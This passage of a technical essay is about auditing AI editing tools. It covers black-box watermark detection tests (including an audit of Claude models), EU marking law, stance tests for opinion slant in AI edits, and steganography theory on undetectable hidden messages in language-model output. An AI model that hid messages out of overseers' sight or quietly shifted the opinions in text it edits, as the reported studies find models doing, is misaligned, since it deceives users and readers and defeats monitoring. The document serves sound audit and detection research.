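The author's revisions weaken the evidence further. If the key uses the four preceding words, replacing one word can spoil the match at that word and the next four. When an author changes one word in ten at random, only 59% of positions keep both the original word and its context. The tool's saved output is therefore much better evidence than the published version. Paraphrasing weakens the evidence even more, and Carmona and colleagues found that it erased most of the signal from watermarks of this type.

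A detection service that returns only a verdict may also be useless for pooling. In the example, all five corrections match by chance 3% of the time. A detector that scores each correction as a match or a miss and has a false alarm rate of 1% could therefore never flag such a document, and submitting a hundred of them would produce a hundred negative results. To pool the evidence, the auditor needs the underlying scores. Nemecek and colleagues also want providers to release these scores, for other reasons, and point out that existing detectors already compute a score internally.

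### Testing for a mark without the key

An auditor who can submit text to the tool can look for a context-keyed watermark by repeating the same four-word context as often as needed. With a fixed key, the same context always favours the same words, so a preference will show up over many requests. Counting words in ordinary documents doesn't expose the mark, because the same four words seldom recur.

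Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, used this idea to test for green lists. They asked a model to complete a sentence with a random choice from four fruits. The sentence began with one of ten openings, such as "I bought", followed by the context, which was one of nine digits repeated several times. They collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations and calculated how often the model chose its most common fruit.

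An unmarked model may mention mangoes often, and more often after some openings than others. But if a run of sevens makes mangoes more likely after nearly every opening, and a run of threes makes them less likely, a context-keyed mark is a good explanation. The test measures how consistently the unusual results group by digit, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

The team designed two more tests for other kinds of watermark:

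| What the watermark does | What the auditor tests | Replies used | Estimated average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours a green list set by the context | Whether the context shifts a word choice consistently | 9,000, plus some to choose the word list | Under $3 |
| Starts each reply at a random point in one fixed sequence of random numbers | Whether long replies to one prompt repeat exactly | 1,000 | Under $0.30 |
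| Switches the mark off when a context repeats | Whether word choices change between a new context and a repeated one | 150 | Under $0.10 |

The second test works because a fixed sequence has a limited number of starting points. With 2,048 starting points, 1,000 requests should produce only about 790 different replies, whereas an unmarked model would produce 1,000 if the replies are long enough.

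On open models that the team had watermarked, each test's median result was positive only for the matching kind of watermark. The team found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. The Gemini result shows little about Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, because the team queried Gemini through the developer interface and Google had deployed SynthID-Text in its consumer products.

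*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) also relies on repeated sampling. It uses pairs of similar prompts that should trigger the same watermark key, then checks whether changing the key shifts the answers to both prompts similarly.

These methods test whether a model has a watermark, but testing whether a particular document has it is harder without the key. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes that providers give an accredited auditor a switch to turn the watermark on and off. The auditor would generate marked and unmarked examples and check which set the document resembles more. Claude's users can't run this test because they don't have such a switch.

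### An audit of Claude

These tests all depend on details that a provider may not disclose. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran the fruit test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had said was watermarked. None of the ten initial versions of the test found a watermark, although the same test detected SynthID-Text on a local model using a similar number of answers.

One possible reason is a feature of SynthID-Text called repeated-context masking, which leaves out the mark when a context has already occurred. Google's reference code checks for earlier occurrences only in the model's reply. The fruit test puts the context in the prompt and asks the model to copy it, so a version that also checked the prompt would treat the context as already used. When Desyatirikov changed the local model's software in this way, the watermark still worked elsewhere, but the test no longer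 found it, and collecting more answers would not have helped. It is unknown whether Anthropic's software works this way.

Some attempts to fix the test produced false positives. When the prompt described the run of digits in words, an unmarked model began to associate particular digits with particular fruits. Another version asked for two lines of text and gave positive results on both Fable and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no watermark at the time.

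The final version showed Claude a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without spaces, so Claude had to compose the context instead of copying it. Only the last digit varied. On Fable, the share of answers naming its most common fruit differed by 57 percentage points between the highest and lowest final digits, after adjusting for the sentence openings. The differences were 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Claude Sonnet 5, both still unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. Desyatirikov had decided in advance that such a pattern of refusals would make the result inconclusive, and reported it as inconclusive.

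By November, Anthropic had added watermarks to Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which happened to make better evidence possible. Desyatirikov repeated the test on both and added two newer models. None of the four models refused any requests.

| Model | Watermark listed? | Difference between final digits | Correlation with Fable's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, September | No | 12 points | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5, November | Yes | 47 points | 0.86 |
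| Haiku 4.5, September | No | 7 points | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5, November | Yes | 13 points | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5, November | Yes | 48 points | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5, November | Yes | 39 points | 0.89 |

The change in Sonnet 5 is the most persuasive result, because the model's name and the prompts stayed the same. A large difference alone would prove little, since Qwen3-8B, an open model with no watermark, produced a difference of 59 points on the same test. A natural preference for certain digits could explain a large difference, but it is much less likely to appear in Sonnet 5 just when Anthropic adds a watermark and to resemble Fable's pattern.

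Desyatirikov concludes that Fable's pattern is most plausibly a watermark with keys that several Claude models share. That seems right but isn't certain, because Sonnet 5 narrowly missed the threshold set for a positive result in November and Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change. Haiku's null result can't be due to the unusual settings that Anthropic warns about, because the audit used the defaults.

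### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

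Article 50 exempts systems that perform an assistive function for standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. This should exempt a tool that corrects commas but not one that turns notes into a report. Many writing tools do both, and it is less clear whether the exemption covers a full rewrite that keeps the meaning. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the European Commission published guidelines on the article on 20 July 2026.

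The exception removes the duty to mark but doesn't forbid marking. Anthropic marks all the text its supported models generate, so even the output of a proofreading tool built on Claude may carry the watermark, including when the tool's maker reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A small software company could therefore sell a tool whose output contains a keyed pattern that the company didn't design and may not know about. The auditor should find out which model the tool uses and what that model's provider has declared.

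The code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and adds no legal duties. It sets out how providers can meet the requirement by using marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. About 190 organisations had signed it by August. Signatories commit to providing detection, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that the code includes no shared test protocol, independent auditor or system for checking text that has passed through several companies' models.

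### Telling a declared mark from an undeclared pattern

A lawful watermark can trigger some of the tests in an audit. If a tool's current output differs from its output from before August 2026, the new watermark may be the only cause. The string comparison that Gao and colleagues used on commercial services was designed to detect this kind of change. A positive result doesn't show whether the tool also has an undeclared pattern.

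Other tests still work because a watermark like Claude's should leave some features of the text unchanged. The words it favors vary with the context, so it is a poor explanation for a tool that writes "although" far more often than honest editors do. Anthropic states that Claude's watermark uses no hidden characters, and Nemecek and colleagues note that public inspection of Claude's text has so far been consistent with this. Zero-width characters in the output would therefore need another explanation.

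A second keyed pattern is harder to separate from the first. Suppose the declared mark normally matches 70% of a tool's corrections, and the tool uses a fifth of them to carry a secret message instead. Those corrections match the declared key only by chance, so the overall rate falls to 66%. An auditor with the key would need about 1,200 corrections for an expected z-score of 3, or 240 documents with five corrections each. But the auditor must already know that 70% is the normal rate for that kind of text, because more predictable drafts would also lower the rate.

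An auditor with the model's probabilities and the watermark's settings could do better by calculating how likely each option was under the declared watermark. No provider has disclosed its full settings. Anthropic says that it doesn't apply the watermark where the text requires an exact output, but it doesn't say how it decides which text qualifies or how much of Claude's output is unmarked. A low match rate could also mean that more of the text is unmarked than the auditor expects.

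### Testing whether the mark varies by user

Anthropic's claim that its watermark does not identify users is the most important one for an auditor to check. The published SynthID-Text method does not encode a message, but a provider could use it to identify people by giving each customer a different key. The provider could then test a text against every key to see which one matched. In the proofreading example, about two dozen documents would give an expected z-score of 4.3, the threshold for testing 1,000 customers' keys.

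Users can't tell from the detection service's answer whether the watermark uses one shared key or many, because the service could try 1,000 keys and still report only that Claude had probably processed the text.

Nemecek and colleagues argue that no external test can distinguish separate keys from a shared one. That is too pessimistic if the keys stay fixed, because separate keys would favour different words in the same context, and an auditor can compare the output from different accounts. Desyatirikov compared models rather than users, but found similar patterns in several of them, as would be expected if they shared a key.

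To compare two accounts, the auditor could choose twenty contexts in which a model picks fairly evenly between two words, and collect fifty replies per context from each account. Suppose the watermark raises the probability of one of the words to 75% in every context. If the accounts have separate keys, they will favour different words in about ten of the contexts, and in those contexts their counts of a given word will typically differ by 25. If the accounts behave alike, the difference has a standard deviation of at most 5. The comparison takes 2,000 requests, and a permutation test can combine the contexts into one result.

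Using ten accounts helps distinguish individual keys from a trial of a new model on some customers. A trial would probably split the accounts into two internally consistent groups, while individual keys would make every account differ from the rest.

If all ten accounts agree, the result is harder to interpret, because they would agree if they shared a key but also if the test couldn't detect the watermark at all, as happened in the first ten tests of Fable. The auditor therefore needs to show first that the test can detect the watermark, ideally by running it on the same model before and after the provider adds one. Agreement would then be good evidence against each of those accounts having its own fixed key. It wouldn't rule out a provider that rotates many keys, singles out customers the auditor can't imitate, or adds an account number in only a few places per document. Checking for those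 would require access to the provider's key records.

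## Edits that consistently shift meaning or opinion

A slant can influence everyone who reads the text, and perhaps the author too, whereas a watermark has an effect only when someone uses the key.

A slant is harder to disguise than a keyed pattern, which can favour different words in different places. To change what readers think, a slant has to push them the same way on average, so averaging over enough documents can expose it.

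Edits can slant several texts the same way without repeating any words. A tool could change "said" to "claimed" in one article, cut a supporting example from another, and move an objection to the last line of a third. An author might accept each edit, and no word would be unusually common across the three articles. To find the slant, an auditor has to score the opinion each text expresses instead of counting words.

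### Experiments with opinionated assistants

Earlier studies had found that biased writing suggestions can affect restaurant and film reviews. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such suggestions can also affect opinions on a public issue in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 adults in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused. Hidden instructions told the model to argue that social media is good when helping 508 of these writers, and that it is bad when helping the other 491. The software repeated the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to go along with writers who strongly disagreed with its assigned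 view.

A separate group of 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. The control group argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

The assistants also shifted the opinions in posts by slower writers. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the shift was 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes and 0.38 among those who took less than 160 seconds, some of whom may have accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. Writers with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

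The writers' own opinions also seemed to shift. In a survey later in the session, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants moved survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. These effects are small, and the experiment didn't test whether they lasted.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on other issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part, and those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The shift also occurred in people who accepted none of the suggestions, so an auditor who reads only the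 finished texts would miss part of the effect.

One possible explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with AI spend less time retrieving ideas from memory and more time evaluating and developing the ideas it offers. Even someone who rejects a suggestion has spent time considering it. This explanation fits the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, where the groups' posts already differed in the first sentence instead of gradually drifting apart.

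An editing tool probably influences authors less than these assistants did. The researchers gave the assistants strong opinions, and 86% of the complete sentences the assistants suggested supported the intended side. The assistants also made suggestions while people were still working out what to say, whereas an editor usually receives a finished draft.

### Whether people notice and whether warnings help

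Few writers in the first experiment noticed the bias. The suggestions were called unbalanced by 10% of writers whose opinion they matched and 30% of those whose opinion they opposed, though more than half of the second group still called them balanced and reasonable. In the follow-up, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them balanced and reasonable. Customer complaints are therefore a poor way to detect a slant, and most will probably come from people who disagree with it.

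General warnings don't seem to help much. The follow-up team tested a disclaimer similar to "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and Science News reports that people were still strikingly easy to persuade.

More specific warnings have worked better in tasks other than writing. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy question with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their minds. ChatGPT was less persuasive when researchers had first warned people that its training data favoured the opposing party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much of an AI system's bias people adopted in a decision task.

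A similar warning might help users of a writing tool, but someone has to measure the slant before a provider can describe it. Warning the author also doesn't help people who read the published text.

### What changes when the request is only to polish

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models shift opinions without being asked. They gave nine models from five families human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked them to improve a post or write a new one based on an argument. They instructed the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

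The detailed results are for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and Twitter posts on six topics. Gemma shifted the average score towards "in favour" on five topics and away from it on the sixth, atheism. The other models gave broadly similar results, though the shift was too small to distinguish from chance for a few combinations of model and topic.

The five topics that Gemma's edits favoured included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which makes a partisan explanation unlikely. Gemma may instead have made rude posts more polite. Attacks on politicians are often rude, so politer versions would seem less hostile. Readers would still see milder criticism than the posters had written.

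The team also asked the models for their opinions, which only partly predicted how they edited (correlation 0.41). The models expressed favourable views of atheism but tended to shift other people's posts against it. An auditor therefore can't measure a tool's slant just by asking for its opinions.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models and converted every version into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the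 same direction, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's point.

Much of the movement may reflect style, because embeddings respond to style as well as meaning. Even the minimal edits increased the use of adjectives by 40% to 87% and reduced pronouns by 31% to 56%. The students were also revising their own work so, unlike an outside editor, they knew what they had meant.

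In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users of the model than among people without access. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that core content survived polishing, while variation in the complexity of people's writing fell by 21% to 50%. Polishing could still introduce a slant, since an essay can keep all its arguments while their emphasis changes. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that AI rewriting made the narrators of personal stories more distant from their experiences and removed words that link causes to effects,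 whether the request was to "improve" the story or just "rewrite" it.

The direction of a shift can depend on the text. *CLEAR* (2025) found that rewriting made English arguments more negative in tone but made a German collection more positive. When models revised the self-driving car essays, they added both positive and negative words. An auditor should therefore test each tool on the kinds of text its customers write.

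### The before-and-after stance test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an editing tool slants articles about a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a city centre. The auditor collects drafts for and against the charge, asks the tool to polish them, and scores each draft before and after editing from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The change in a draft is its score after editing minus its score before. If the auditor submits a draft several times, they should average its changes so that each draft counts once.

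The auditor then averages the changes separately for drafts in favour (*F*) and drafts against (*A*), and calculates

slant = (*F* + *A*) / 2

Keeping the sides separate matters because some tools make every argument more forceful. Such a tool might raise the scores of favourable drafts by 0.04 and lower those of opposing drafts by 0.04. The formula would give a slant of zero. But with 300 favourable drafts and 100 opposing ones, the average change across all drafts would be +0.02, and the tool's edits would seem to favour the charge.

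An author who asks only for polishing presumably wants their opinion left alone, so the ideal slant is zero. In practice, scores can also move because of changes in style. The auditor should therefore give the same drafts to reference editors, the other human or AI editors whose work helps to set the baseline. With 200 drafts on each side and five reference editors, the results might look like this:

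| | Drafts in favour | Drafts against | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool under audit | +0.060 | +0.020 | +0.040 |
| Average of reference editors | +0.030 | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| Difference | +0.030 | +0.030 | +0.030 |

Suppose the difference between the tool's change and the reference editors' average change has a standard deviation of 0.15 across drafts. With 400 drafts, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.15/√400, or 0.0075. The 95% confidence interval is 0.030 ± 1.96 × 0.0075, or about 0.015 to 0.045. The interval excludes zero, so chance variation between drafts is unlikely to explain the mean difference.

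Nobody could see this slant in a single article. If the differences follow a bell curve, the tool's version would be more favourable to the charge than the reference average for 58% of drafts, compared with 50% without the slant.

The interval doesn't account for how much honest editors differ from one another. If the five editors' slants range from −0.01 to 0.03, the tool's 0.04 is higher than all of them, but a sixth similar editor would have a one-in-six chance of having the highest slant. The auditor would need more editors to call the tool's slant abnormal.

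### How a scoring error imitates a slant

If the scoring model rates every text 0.1 too high, subtracting the original text's score from the edited text's score removes the error. Subtraction doesn't remove errors that depend on something the tool changes.

For example, a scoring model trained on posts in which opponents of the charge made more spelling mistakes might treat correct spelling as a sign of support. A tool that fixed only spelling would then raise the scores of drafts on both sides, just as a tool slanted toward support would. Collecting more drafts wouldn't correct this, just as it wouldn't correct an error in the baseline.

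Other models that judge text may have a similar weakness. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) examines models that estimate whether evidence supports a claim. It measures how the estimate changes after a language model is told to polish the claim without changing its meaning, and argues that even everyday polishing can affect the result.

Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their scoring method by adding political viewpoints to the editing instructions. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. This is good evidence that the scores respond to real changes in opinion, but they could also respond to style.

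To check for that, an auditor can ask people to correct the spelling and style of some drafts without changing the argument, then have other readers confirm that the opinion hasn't changed. If the scores move anyway, the error comes from the scoring model. Reference editors cancel this error completely only if they polish as heavily as the tool. If the tool's heavier polishing accounted for 0.02 of the difference in the congestion charge example, the remaining slant would be 0.01, with an interval from about −0.005 to 0.025, and the auditor could no longer rule out zero.

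Selecting drafts by score can cause another error. If the auditor keeps only drafts that the scoring model puts on the correct side, some will be there because of a random scoring error that may not recur after editing. On average, this moves scores on both sides towards the middle. The two shifts cancel in the slant formula if the model is equally accurate on both sides, but otherwise they produce a false slant.

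Human readers can check a sample of the scores. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, judges who labelled the same sentence agreed 84.1% of the time. For an audit, readers should see the original and edited versions in random order, without knowing which is which.

### How a small shift could grow

A shift of 0.03 may seem too small to matter, but its effect could grow if many people use the same tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues explored this with a mathematical model of a social network. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion, with weight *λ*, and the opinions in other people's edited posts, with weight 1 − *λ*. Editing moves each post a fraction *a* of the way towards a fixed opinion. If everyone uses the tool, everyone has the same *λ*, and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the long-run shift in the average opinion equals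 the shift from one round of editing multiplied by

(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*a*)

With *λ* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.9, so a shift of 0.03 would grow to nearly 0.06. Lowering *λ* to 0.1, which means people hold less firmly to their starting opinions, raises the multiplier to about 4.7.

The team also simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the shifts they had measured in Gemma's edits. When 60% of users edited their posts with Gemma, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. In the simulation, people keep absorbing edited posts without becoming suspicious or hearing much from elsewhere, so the multiplier on an actual platform could be much smaller.

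### Accident or plan

The main objection to calling a slant manipulation is that it may be unintended. Jakesch and colleagues pointed out that a language model "may be opinionated by accident", and the results for polishing mostly support this. Models from competing companies produced similar shifts, which Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest may be due to overlapping training data. A company also has no obvious reason to deliberately favour both Clinton and Trump.

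A slant is more plausibly deliberate if it appears in one company's tool but not in others built on the same model, especially if it helps that company. Suppose a tool softened criticism of its owner but not of similar firms, and only for journalists' accounts. An auditor could test for this by swapping company names and comparing accounts. Even if the test confirmed the pattern, the model might have learned it from flattering articles about the owner, though that wouldn't easily explain why only journalists were affected. The provider's instructions to the model, training records and staff messages would provide stronger evidence.

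Tsirtsis and colleagues were able to trace one slant to its source because X, formerly Twitter, had published the instructions for its "Explain this post" feature. The feature uses the AI model Grok to add context to posts, not to edit them. The team ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Each answer contained three claims, for 1,170 in total, and another model classified their stance. Grok's claims supported the views in pro-life posts more often than those in pro-choice posts, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% interval: 9 to 38).

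The team then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Without the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Whoever wrote or approved that guideline, presumably someone at X, may not have been thinking about abortion.

An auditor with access to a writing tool's instructions could run the same kind of test. If the slant disappears when the auditor removes an instruction, that instruction contributes to it. If the slant remains without any of the provider's instructions, the model's training is the likely source.

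The auditor can measure the effect without knowing whether the slant was intended. An author whose criticism has become milder has the same complaint either way, and readers see the same text. The provider can also start correcting the slant before anyone knows how it arose. A provider that learns of the slant and leaves it in place has chosen to keep it, even if it began by accident.

The EU AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that this wouldn't cover the features they studied, because influencing votes is not their stated purpose. They also doubt that the EU's Digital Services Act would protect people from this kind of bias, although it requires very large platforms to address certain harmful effects, including effects on civic discourse.

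Intent also affects how an auditor should plan later tests. A company that slants edits on purpose could stop doing so on the topics it expects the auditor to score and continue slanting edits on others. The auditor should therefore keep some topics private, as with the list of features.

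## Patterns that tests on the text cannot detect

Some ways of hiding a message don't change the statistics of the text at all, so an auditor with a perfect baseline and a million documents can still miss it.

### How much evidence a text can supply

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the auditor's task as a choice between two explanations: either an ordinary source produced the text, or a source that hides messages did. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between the two, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

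*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that an honest editor produces the text *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that an editor hiding a message produces it. The sum runs over every possible text.

If editors write "begin" 90% of the time and "commence" 10% of the time, a tool that hides a full bit in each choice will use each word half the time, so *D* is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits per choice. A tool that keeps the 90/10 split has a *D* of zero and can still hide up to 0.47 bits per choice.

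*D* is the average evidence that each choice in an honest text gives against the hidden message. Evidence from independent choices adds up, so ten choices give about 5.3 bits, or odds of roughly 40 to 1. Likewise, *N* independent documents give *N* times the *D* of one document. A tool that writes "although" 52% of the time instead of 50% has a *D* of only 0.0012 bits per choice, but 15,625 choices give 18 bits, or odds of about 270,000 to 1. The expected z-score for that sample was 5.

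The total, *ND*, also limits every possible test. A test that never flags an honest editor has a probability of at least 2^(−*ND*) of missing one that hides messages. If the total across all documents is 0.1 bits, the test will miss such an editor at least 93% of the time.

When *D* is zero, *N* times *D* is zero too. Every text is equally probable under both explanations, so no text is evidence for one over the other. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) concludes that no statistical test can then reliably detect the message. Using more documents or a better neural network doesn't change this.

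This holds only if *D* is zero for the whole collection. If a tool reuses the same ten coin tosses in every document, each document will look like an honest editor's work, but comparing two of them will reveal the same choices. *D* can't be zero for a slant that makes the tool's edits more favourable to one side than an honest editor's would be.

### Why the square root law still holds

The square root law applies to imperfect methods, whose *D* is above zero. If a tool forces a small fraction *e* of its evenly balanced choices, *D* is about 0.72*e*² per choice, so *n* choices supply about 0.72*ne*² bits of evidence. To keep that total fixed as *n* grows, *e* must shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, which gives the law. When *D* is zero, the choices supply no evidence and the law doesn't apply, so Filler's dissertation treats perfectly secure systems separately.

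*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) defines secure capacity as the highest rate, in bits per symbol, at which the chances of detection and of a decoding error both fall to zero as the text gets longer. Against the best possible test, a method subject to the square root law has a secure capacity of zero, because the share of choices it can use keeps shrinking, while a perfect method can maintain a steady rate however long the text is. Harmsen and Pearlman also stress that capacity depends on the detector as much as on the channel, so any estimate of how much a tool could safely hide assumes a particular test.

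### Patterns that would take too long to find

A pattern can also be safe from detection when *D* is above zero, if finding it would take more computing than anyone has. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, define this kind of security through a game:

1. The warden collects as many ordinary texts as they like.
2. The warden then gets access to an unknown source, which either hides messages of the warden's choosing or ignores them and produces ordinary text.
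3. The warden guesses which source it is.

The warden's advantage is the difference between how often they guess "hidden messages" when there are some and how often they guess it when there are none. The system is secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden with a realistic amount of computing time. "Negligible" means that as the key gets longer, the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length.

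Hopper and colleagues proved that such systems exist if one-way functions do. They are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. The proof shows that any warden who could win the game could also break the underlying cryptography.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, obtained a matching result for watermarks. No feasible test can distinguish the marked model from the original without the key, even if the tester can choose each prompt freely after seeing the previous answers. The provider, who has the key, can detect the mark in any output that involved enough randomness.

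Christ and colleagues also proved that a tester with unlimited computing could detect any such watermark. If the key has 128 bits and nearly every output carries the mark, about 1,300 outputs from each model would be enough, but the tester would have to try all 2¹²⁸ keys. A tester looking for a keyed preference between "although" and "though" would also have too many keys to try. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, therefore defines undetectability only for testers with limited computing time. Christ and colleagues note that even unlimited computing can't detect the watermark if the key is a long list of random values and the software uses each value only once, but such a key must grow with the amount of text.

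The keyless tests for ordinary watermarks don't solve this problem. Gloaguen and colleagues note that their tests for green lists and for fixed random sequences rely on answers with little randomness, where an undetectable watermark is inactive. They also wrote in 2024 that nobody had validated the scheme by Christ and colleagues experimentally and that it seemed too slow to be practical.

### Language models that hide messages without a trace

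Software that runs a language model has the exact probability of each possible next token, so it can choose tokens that encode a message without changing how often each one appears. Yan and colleagues list four methods, published between 2023 and 2026, that leave the model's probabilities unchanged at every step: iMEC, Discop, SparSamp and RRC. This explains why detectors did no better than chance on the scheme by Yan and Murawaki.

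*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) extended the undetectable watermark to carry a message. In one example, Llama 2 wrote an email that a student meant to send anonymously, asking a professor for an easier exam. About 150 words of the email contained the student's initials, encoded in 10 bits. Zamir reports that the method adds little work to text generation and that the message can grow in proportion to the length of the output.

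For these methods, *D* compares the text with the same model's ordinary output, not with human writing. *D* is zero only if the keys are perfectly random. If the software reuses a short key, the patterns exist but are too hard to find.

### Few free choices

Light editing poorly meets some of the conditions these methods require. All the methods need randomness. Hopper and colleagues require the most likely version of every block of text to have a probability below one half. If honest editors write "begin" 90% of the time, a block needs seven such choices to meet this requirement. A 500-word text with ten such choices would contain only one block.

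The watermark by Christ and colleagues stays off until the output contains a set amount of randomness, roughly as many bits as the key has. With a 128-bit key, a full rewrite with one bit of randomness per word would turn the watermark on after about 128 words, but a light edit with a total of 10 bits across 500 words would never turn it on.

To stay undetectable, a scheme has to wait until an output contains enough randomness before marking it. Christ and colleagues proved that if a scheme marks outputs with only *t* bits of randomness, a tester can detect it with a number of queries that grows exponentially with *t*, which is practical when *t* is small.

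Suppose a draft offers ten evenly balanced two-way choices, giving 1,024 possible edited versions, and a tool uses five of those choices to encode the customer's account number. If an auditor submits the draft 1,000 times from one account, an honest tool that chooses at random will return about 640 different versions, while the encoding tool can return only 32. An honest tool that edits consistently might also return few versions, so the auditor should repeat the test from a second account. The two accounts would have about 400 versions in common if the tool were honest and chose at random, and none if it encoded a different number for each account. This test could fail if the code also changed with something the recipient knows, such as the date.

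An auditor who only collects finished work can't run this test, because they see each draft only once. If the ten choices in a document are evenly balanced, an encrypted message in them looks exactly like ten coin tosses, and ten thousand such documents look like a hundred thousand coin tosses. Having few free choices limits how much a tool can hide in each document, but it doesn't make the message easier to find across many documents.

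### A human draft and later changes

Hopper and colleagues also assume that the hider can sample from the ordinary source repeatedly from the same starting point. They call this the weakest point of all their constructions, because a person can't write a sentence again as if for the first time. The assumption is less of a problem for an AI editor, because software can run the model on the same human draft as often as needed. A tool that has to pass for a human copy editor would be in a much worse position, because the probabilities it has to match are unknown.

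According to Yan and colleagues, methods based on language models generally assume that the sender and recipient share the prompt. An editing tool's prompt includes the author's draft, which a recipient who sees only the published article doesn't have. Zamir's method can decode the text without the prompt, but it needs randomness spread fairly evenly through the text, and a lightly edited article has long stretches of the author's unchanged words. Yan and colleagues also note that methods that modify an existing text, rather than write a new one, have not been proved secure.

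The author may then revise the text again, and Zamir acknowledges that the hidden message is not very robust to edits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass explain in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) that the original undetectable watermark survives only if a large block of text stays unchanged. Later schemes can survive changes to a fixed share of the tokens, but they need much more randomness in each token.

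Mazor and colleagues reduce that requirement to one bit of randomness in a fixed share of the tokens, over a long enough passage. Their watermark can then survive the random replacement of almost half the tokens. A light edit with ten choices between two equally likely wordings in 500 words has one bit per fifty words, so the passage would probably have to be very long. Authors are also especially likely to replace words from the tool that they dislike, so their revisions are not random and remove choices that carried the message.

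A long, perfectly hidden message is therefore much more plausible in a full rewrite than in a light edit. A short message, such as a customer number, would be easier to send because a tool could hide it in each of the customer's documents, encrypted differently each time, until one copy survived.

### Testing the reader instead of the text

Even if tests on the text find nothing, the recipient's behaviour might reveal a hidden message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, start from the idea that people hide messages in order to use them. A hidden message should therefore help a reader who knows the code (the receiver) more than an equally able reader who doesn't (the sentinel).

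The auditor chooses a task with known answers and measures how well each reader does it with and without the text. If *U* is a reader's score, such as the percentage of correct answers, the text's usefulness to that reader is

*I* = *U*(with the text) − *U*(without the text)

The steganographic gap is the difference between its usefulness to the two readers:

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel)

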